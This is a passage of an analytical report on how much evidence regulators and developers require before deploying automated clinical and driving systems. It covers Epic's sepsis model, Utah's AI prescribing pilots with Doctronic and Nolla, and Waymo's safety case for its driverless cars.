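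Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, tested the new version in silent mode before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.89 with the consensus definition and 0.85 with one the government uses to track sepsis. At a balanced alert level, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead, but only 11% of its flags were right. The researchers found a net benefit only at low thresholds, which suit a hospital that considers a false alarm far less harmful than a missed case.

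The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, so the new version may still depend partly on those suspicions.

Neither study measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model saves lives, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. They doubt the result because staff watching for sepsis may record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care didn't improve. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, as MASAI did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the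 strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials.

Such a trial would be large, but a company with hundreds of hospitals as customers could easily run it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the sepsis death rate from 9% to 8%, researchers would need about 24,000 patients with sepsis, half of them with alerts and half without. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases in about a year, so it would need 13 years to reach that number alone. A hundred hospitals with 500 cases a year each would need about six months. Epic could have made the rollout itself a trial by turning the alerts on for a random half of patients when it first released the model.

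### What US device rules require

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates products that count as medical devices and can demand evidence before they go on sale. In December 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude some software that supports clinical decisions. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so mammography software such as Transpara needs FDA clearance. The exclusion can cover software that makes recommendations to clinicians from a patient's records if, among other conditions, the clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves.

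The regulatory status of sepsis alerts was uncertain for years. According to an FDA timeline, the agency published draft guidance on the exclusion in 2017 and 2019 and a final version only in September 2022. Epic had released both versions of its model by then. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is not legally binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still regards software for time-critical decisions as a device because clinicians may have no time to check the basis for its recommendations. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but the CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists sepsis alerts among the guidance's examples of device functions.

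In other respects the FDA has been loosening its rules. Its commissioner said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made them without asking for public comment. The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

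The rules explain only part of the difference between the two systems. The FDA can clear image software without a randomised trial. MASAI took place because Swedish researchers wanted such a trial and found public and charitable money for it. When a product falls outside the device rules, or its status is unclear, each hospital decides how much evidence to ask for. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

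### Do high stakes slow adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where its errors are dangerous. They say that organisations need time to learn whether a system is safe, and that regulators such as the FDA hold back unsafe ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis model to show that a developer's own tests can miss a serious fault.

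The sepsis model doesn't fit well with the claim that high stakes slow adoption. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it within about three years, with little public information on its accuracy. It was easy to install because they already used Epic's records software. The high stakes also encouraged adoption, because sepsis kills many patients and federal agencies judge hospitals on it, so hospitals badly wanted help. And since a doctor had to act on each alert, a false alarm may have seemed like a harmless reminder. Misses were also hard to notice, because a patient whose sepsis the model overlooked looks much like any other patient whose sepsis was caught late.

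Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the first version was a simple statistical model, the kind doctors have used for decades, and that the slow spread they describe concerns newer and more complex systems. MASAI fits their view better, since nearly five years passed between the first scan and the final results. But Lund University reports that many Swedish regions had started using AI in screening by the time those results came out. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there is "a rather low bar to get started", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing are a more recent sign that high stakes do not always keep AI out of medicine.

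Slow change can also leave patients with the worse product. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

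## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah's published contracts for AI prescribing set how many cases a doctor must check before the software can act without prior review, whereas the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model mostly decided for themselves how much evidence they needed. In January 2026, Utah allowed Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In October, it allowed Nolla Health's software to diagnose acne and write the first prescription.

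Both pilots run in a regulatory sandbox, where a state sets aside a rule for one company, temporarily and under supervision, to learn whether the rule should change. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* permits this where a law or rule might impede the use of an AI technology. For these pilots, the obstacle was that only licensed professionals can authorise prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates each agreement, and the agency that regulates the profession must also sign it. An agreement lasts at most 12 months unless the office extends it, and the office can end it at any time.

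### How the software handles a renewal

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the steps for checking a patient's prescription. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for newer prescriptions. If one has a different dose, a Utah-licensed physician takes over.

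Otherwise the software asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medications, allergies, changes in their health, and whether they have had the tests they need. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass a case to a physician (an escalation) when the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

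About 190 drugs are eligible. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written four months after the launch, explains that the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The remaining drugs still differ widely in how much harm a mistake could do. The list includes vitamin C, folic acid and melatonin, and needlessly renewing any of these wastes a few dollars. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, anticoagulants that prevent strokes by slowing clotting. A patient who keeps taking one after developing a stomach ulcer could bleed to death, and a patient who runs out could have a stroke.

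The memorandum proposes extra checks for the riskier drugs. Before each renewal of an anticoagulant, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, planned surgery and similar warning signs, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure pill, the office wants a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the office's claim that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and has since removed both it and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

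### When physicians stop checking first

The agreement loosens human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software issues renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so at least 90% of the renewals the software approves could go out without a doctor seeing them. In the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, state senator Kirk Cullimore said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

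Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. Neither account matches the contract as signed, but the state has since changed the 250-prescription rule. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, whereas each group of medications now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move. Its list of changes covers the move into phase two but not the reviews during it, so physicians should still have to review every renewal in that phase.

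The new rule is much safer for the dangerous drugs. Suppose 2% of renewals are for anticoagulants (an invented figure). The first 250 renewals would include about five of them, and under the old rule the software could have begun issuing anticoagulants by itself based on those five. Under the new rule it would first need 250 anticoagulant renewals, which would take about 12,500 renewals of all kinds.

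However, the number is the same for every group, so a group's wait depends on how popular its drugs are rather than how dangerous they are. The agreement's drug list puts vitamins in a class with stomach medicines, and if the groups follow those classes, the same number applies to vitamins and anticoagulants. The office has promised that "the evidence we require rises with the risk", and it has applied that principle to the choice of drugs and to the extra checks it proposed, but not to this number.

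The office also now counts prescriptions, while the original agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 250 prescriptions come from 120 people, they provide less independent evidence than prescriptions from 250 people would.

### What 250 cases can reveal

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would put the error rate below about 1.2%, or 1 in 83. That is enough to expose a common fault, such as misreading the dose on a certain type of label. It is weak evidence about rare and serious errors. If the software makes one serious error in every 2,000 renewals, the chance that at least one appears among *n* renewals is

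$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

which is about 12% for 250 renewals and 46% for 1,250. The software would be slightly more likely than not to get through both phases without making that error once. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the state would need about 6,000 cases.

Phase three would not quickly make up for this. Suppose the software then issues 10,000 renewals a month, five of them with serious errors. A 5% sample would include at least one of those errors in only 23% of months, and a 10% sample in 41%. Patients or pharmacists may notice an error before a reviewer does, and Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of, but those reports come only after a patient has been hurt.

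Reviewing a prescription after it is issued is less risky for a renewal than for a new drug, because the patient is already taking it. A physician who spots a mistake the next day can phone the patient and the pharmacy, and for most drugs on the list the mistake will not yet have caused harm. This only works if the review is prompt. The state says the phase-two review takes place soon after the prescription goes out, but the agreement sets no deadline.

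The software may also change during the pilot. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That would probably help many patients, but renewals approved by a cautious version are poor evidence about a more permissive one. The agreement provides for continuous improvement and does not restart the count after a change. Once a system is in use, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, calls this general problem "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

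### What agreement with doctors measures

When Doctronic applied to join the sandbox, its main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the study was still the only publication about the technology and had not been independently reviewed.

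The first field data cover five months of the pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either physician was counted. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

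Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, the software would have recommended 180 renewals. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of them, and both physicians would have questioned about five. With numbers that small, the true share of recommended renewals that both would question could plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

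The two tests measure different skills, so the drop from 99.2% to 91% doesn't mean that the software got worse. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, and the study compared the software's diagnosis and treatment plan with the clinician's. Many minor illnesses call for the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, which probably explains why the plans almost always matched even though nearly a fifth of the diagnoses did not. With a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the software has to detect what has changed since then, such as failing kidneys or a pregnancy. A program could be excellent at recognising a sinus infection and still miss that a patient on blood-pressure pills has started fainting.

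Agreement rates also look high when most cases are easy. Assume that physicians would have renewed the prescription wherever they called an escalation overly cautious. They would then have renewed about 74% of all requests:

$$0.72 \times 0.91 + 0.28 \times 0.31 \approx 0.74$$

A program that approved every request would therefore have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's software agreed with them in about 85% of all cases, counting both its recommendations and its escalations. That is about 11 percentage points better than approving everything, a smaller margin than the 91% figure suggests.

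The 97% is harder to interpret because only the renewals that the first physician questioned went to a second one, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would presumably have questioned some. If two physicians each independently questioned 9% of renewals, 99% would have approval from at least one physician, but only 83% would have approval from both. Coding agents show the same gap between succeeding on at least one try and succeeding on every try.

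State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's presentation to the medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement among clinicians is a fairer standard than perfection, since competent doctors differ over whether a blood test is overdue. But the reviewers judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient has been passing black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the software never asks about it, the reviewer may notice the missing question but cannot know the answer. The software and both physicians could then agree on a dangerous renewal.

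An agreement rate also counts a request for one more blood test the same as a missed haemorrhage. Doctronic has therefore been rating the risk of each disagreement on a published scale. About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the highest rating so far was "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate for deciding whether to loosen review, although the company supplied them. It would be better still to track patient outcomes, such as bleeds, hospital visits and missed doses, and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

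### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software was live, although Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its results with the board. The board believes that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that people who keep refilling without reassessment may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

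The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They also argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the officials suggested that the board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by acting outside a public meeting.

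The state has the better argument about phase one. A patient whose renewal needs a physician's approval runs about the same risk as a patient of any online clinic, and the physicians' decisions produce the evidence that Utah lacked. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic could have collected much of it in silent mode, by running its software on requests that clinics were already handling. Phase one is a reasonable substitute if the physicians actually check the recommendations. They questioned 9% of them, which suggests that they were not simply approving everything.

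The dispute over the later phases is harder to settle. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot show this, and that evaluators should check whether the software misses significant problems or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could weaken physicians' review even while that review continues.

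In the state's defence, delay can also do harm. The office's memorandum cites estimates that link patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including its cost. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share of the deaths attributed to that friction would be around 375 a year. This is a generous upper limit on the deaths that easier renewals could prevent, because many of these people would not use Doctronic and some could not afford the drug even with a valid prescription.

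The software's value depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Software that made a serious error in 1 in 2,000 renewals would still do more good than harm if it prevented equally serious lapses in treatment more often than that. Nobody has measured either rate yet. The office said in its status update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases. This order makes sense for safety, but it means the office may have to decide on phase two without knowing how much patients gain. Once patients start using the software, the office will need a comparison group to learn whether they would have renewed their prescriptions without it.

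The two sides also disagree about what a normal renewal looks like. The board describes a careful reassessment. The office replies in its memorandum that clinics often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, from their own records. Mello, in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, adds that prescribers get no pay for renewals requested by email, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. She thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis, not outright dismissal. (She is also on the office's healthcare advisory group.)

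The office concedes that these comparisons are only a partial defence. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it does not reliably show a new diagnosis, declining kidney function or a note from last week telling the patient to stop taking a drug. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that this information matters most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic treats.

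Critics wanted the state to require access to each patient's full health record. The office decided against it, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and these adults are among those the pilot might help most. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the record or arrange a free video visit, and note the reason if a patient declines both. This seems a good tradeoff for an allergy pill, but it would be a poor one for an anticoagulant without the extra questions and laboratory results that the office also proposed.

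### Nolla's acne pilot

Nolla announced on 5 October 2026 that the state had authorised its pilot, which it will roll out in three stages (Lund, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, 2026). Nolla's pilot was one of three new ones. The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

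Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla's diagnoses the patient and chooses the first treatment. But it can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The software cannot override rules that block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

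| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and prescribe a first treatment |
| Drugs | About 190, from vitamins to anticoagulants | Low-risk acne treatments for the skin |
| Review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Every prescription in stage one, by two physicians |
| Review after issue | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Weekly reviews in stage two |
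| Later review | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original contract | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Nolla's column follows the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the review stages for pilots of this kind. The two physicians in stage one must work independently, and the software must meet its targets "across hundreds of cases" before the company can apply to move to stage two.

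The office justifies the extra scrutiny by arguing that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than continuing one. It does, but a mistake in starting a treatment doesn't necessarily do more harm. A badly chosen acne cream will usually irritate the skin until the patient stops using it, while a wrongly renewed anticoagulant can kill. Based on the potential harm, the case for a second physician is stronger for Doctronic's riskiest drugs than for Nolla's creams.

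The office does not say how many hundreds of cases it has in mind. Reviewing 300 cases without finding an error would put the error rate below about 1%. That may be enough when errors are mild and reversible, but not for the rare patient whose "acne" is something more serious. That patient's safety depends largely on whether the software recognises when to refer someone.

The 95% requirement sets a minimum that a system must reach to proceed, whereas Doctronic's original contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark without giving a minimum. Even in a test of just 100 cases, a system that truly agreed with physicians 90% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more. The test would also reject some good systems, since one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail nearly four times in ten. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of the requirement and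 its 97% rate would meet it, so the state has to specify which kind of agreement counts.

The ban on missed hard stops can be tested only on patients who should trigger one, and there may be few of them. If 12 of 300 applicants are pregnant, even a perfect record on pregnancy means only 12 correct decisions. Before launch, testers can add hundreds of simulated patients, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing.

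The office also requires a rollback in these newer pilots after any severe harm, critical failure or data breach. The company must report the event within 24 hours. The software then loses its permission to act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

### Who answers for a mistake

Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also limited damages to $200 or six months of the customer's fees, whichever was greater. The company charged $4 per renewal, so the limit would have been $200 for most patients. The office objected to these terms in May, four months after the launch, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals.

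Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, forbids terms that disclaim or limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output, and Nolla had to submit its terms for review before starting. The office now also says that companies in the sandbox must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or set aside their own money, before they enrol a patient. A company that has to pay for its errors has more reason to look for them, which matters because patients can hardly judge for themselves whether it has looked hard enough.

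It is less clear how accountable Doctronic's physicians are. The office says that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the original agreement, the state promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the physician would have less reason to fear for their licence, and that fear is part of what normally makes doctors careful about what they sign.

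### Outside review and the state of the pilots

Seven months after its launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. Nolla's 12-month term began only when the company made its software available to customers. Its pilot started in the first stage, with physicians approving every prescription.

Most of what is publicly known about Doctronic's performance comes from its own physicians. An outside team did attack the software to look for weaknesses, and found some that a determined user might exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and prevented the software from dispensing controlled drugs. It has also started an independent review of the data Doctronic reports. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots,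 outside evaluators* that the office also brought in outside evaluators when it announced the new pilots in October. Auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine records of the software's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and test its safeguards.

The medical board now has a working group that meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals before they are approved, which the board had no chance to do with Doctronic. In its presentation, the office asked for the board's help with about 40 new proposals.

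## Waymo's driverless cars and the safety case

The first 250 prescriptions in Utah's pilots were too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 2,000 cases. Driverless cars raise the same problem on a far larger scale, because about one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US cities. It opened the service to the public long before it had driven enough miles to compare its death rate with human drivers'. It relied on simulation, track tests and internal reviews, which it later organised into a formal safety case.

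### Why road miles are not enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The calculation is the rule of three again, with miles as the trials. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile and *C* is the confidence required, the number of clean miles *n* follows from

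$$(1-F)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

For 95% confidence and the human death rate, this gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-3.0}{-1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it, and their software would change many times in that period. If a single death occurred during testing, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

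Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a certain limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet injures people less often than human drivers do.

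The calculation treats the testers as if they knew nothing about the car except its mileage. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that nobody would develop such a vehicle without first taking many precautions, and argues for asking how much the miles add to the engineers' existing confidence. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that their car is three times as deadly as human drivers and a 90% chance that it is ten times safer. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that the car is the dangerous kind falls to about 2%. If they had initially put that chance at 50%, it would still be 17%. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the engineers' initial estimate.

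Most of that earlier confidence has to come from tests in which danger is more common than on the road. On a closed course, testers can make a car face a hundred sudden cut-ins in a day. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating traffic that behaves dangerously much more often than real traffic, then correcting the results for the difference. If dangerous cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on real roads, each crash they cause counts as a thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the simulation models real drivers. The paper also cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testing only rare events would miss many of the situations that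 lead to crashes.

### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case connects these kinds of evidence to a claim that someone can check. The example below concerns one hazard, a driverless car entering a freeway lane closed for roadworks. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On freeways in this city, the car enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the lane closures it meets |
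| Why this limit is reasonable | The fleet meets 50 closures a day, so it would enter one about every 200 days at most, and the car also brakes for people |
| Why the car meets it | It recognises cones, signs and work vehicles, and changes lane early |
| Evidence | 30,000 simulated closures and 600 real ones with a safety driver, with no entries |
| Limitations | Engineers built the simulated closures from recordings made in two cities |
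| Alternative considered | Avoiding every freeway with planned roadworks, which would not help with emergency closures |

Setting out the argument like this makes its weak points easier to find. The 600 real closures show only that the rate is below about 1 in 200, so the claim depends almost entirely on the simulation. If crews elsewhere mark closures with flares and the simulation contains none, the 30,000 clean runs don't test how the car responds to them. A critic could also challenge the limit. If the fleet grows tenfold and meets 500 closures a day, the same rate allows an entry every 20 days, and the case no longer holds even though the cars are the same.

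### Waymo's method

Waymo's safety case is much larger, and the company has published the method but not the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that the case's overall claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the car industry. They divide hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a sensor's blind spot. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

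Waymo classifies its tests for behavioural hazards by how severe the harm could be, whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one, which skill is tested, whether all systems are working, and whether the result describes single events or overall rates. This helps expose gaps in the testing. For example, one set of tests compares the car with a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. These tests cover only conflicts that other road users start while the car is working normally, so Waymo needs other tests for conflicts the car starts and for driving with a broken sensor.

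For each method, Waymo then has to argue that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car has met it. Its template has columns for the argument, the evidence, the limitations and the alternatives staff rejected.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a version of its system is ready for release.

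| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver when other road users cause a conflict |
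| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, especially near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | Scores on traffic-law tests, and violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
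| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly do |
| Risk management | Whether risks still above "very low" after safeguards have been resolved on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, and readiness to suspend all or part of the service |

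Three levels of staff take part in each release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a pass mark after seeing the result.

The Safety Board also decides how to release a new version. It can exclude a condition the system handles less well, such as dense fog, from the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car may operate). It can send the new version to a few cars at first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow more miles in one city than another. These limits reduce expected harm by reducing how much the new version drives. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the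 company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets in the 2025 paper. They say that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, which is a fair point about common standards but doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish its own targets. Waymo gives no criterion formal priority and combines them qualitatively in its final judgement, although single events have blocked releases. An outsider can therefore learn what Waymo considers but not how well a version must perform. Liu and colleagues complain that details of companies' testing remain largely inaccessible, and propose tests that an outside body could run without access to the software.

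### Confirmation bias and Waymo's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and often assemble the argument after finishing the design. She thinks they would learn more by looking for ways the system could cause an accident.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who compiled the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They failed to deal properly with the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. A long record of good driving could encourage the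 same assumption about a driverless car.

Favarò and colleagues answer Leveson directly in their 2023 paper. Waymo added the columns for limitations and rejected alternatives to make the safety experts who write the case question their own claims. These experts are independent of the staff who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. Favarò and colleagues also argue that Waymo builds safety into development from the start instead of justifying a finished product.

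These measures should help, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The alternatives column is also a weaker protection than it sounds, because authors use it to record why they rejected an alternative, and they can easily fill it with alternatives that nobody seriously wanted. An outside reviewer with the right to see the evidence and publish a disagreement would be a better answer to Leveson. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument shows only that its authors can explain themselves, not that the driving system is good.

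### From safety drivers to freeways

Google began the project in 2009 with trained operators behind the wheel. By 2015, according to Kalra and Paddock, its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. When an operator takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done and learn from any mistake without anyone being hurt. This works only while the operator is paying attention, which becomes harder as the car improves.

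Waymo usually offers driverless rides to its own employees before it offers them to the public. Employees know the risks and can describe faults in detail, but the pedestrians and drivers around them have not agreed to those risks. In 2020 the company opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the public and published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, which explains that monitoring after each launch shows whether the cars perform as the reviewers predicted.

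Liu and colleagues counted 10 US cities with public Waymo service by early 2026. In November, Paoletto (2026) gave the number as 15 in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. She describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. A new city can bring weather, road layouts and local habits that the cars have rarely encountered, so experience in Phoenix is only partial evidence of how they will perform in Atlanta.

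Waymo added freeways late in its rollout. Its employees began taking driverless rides on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, but the public could not ride on freeways until November 2025. Freeway driving is simpler in some ways because there are no crossings and few pedestrians, but errors there can do more damage. A car at 65 miles per hour has 4.7 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30, and often has nowhere safe to stop. A year later, the company allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

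### The crash record

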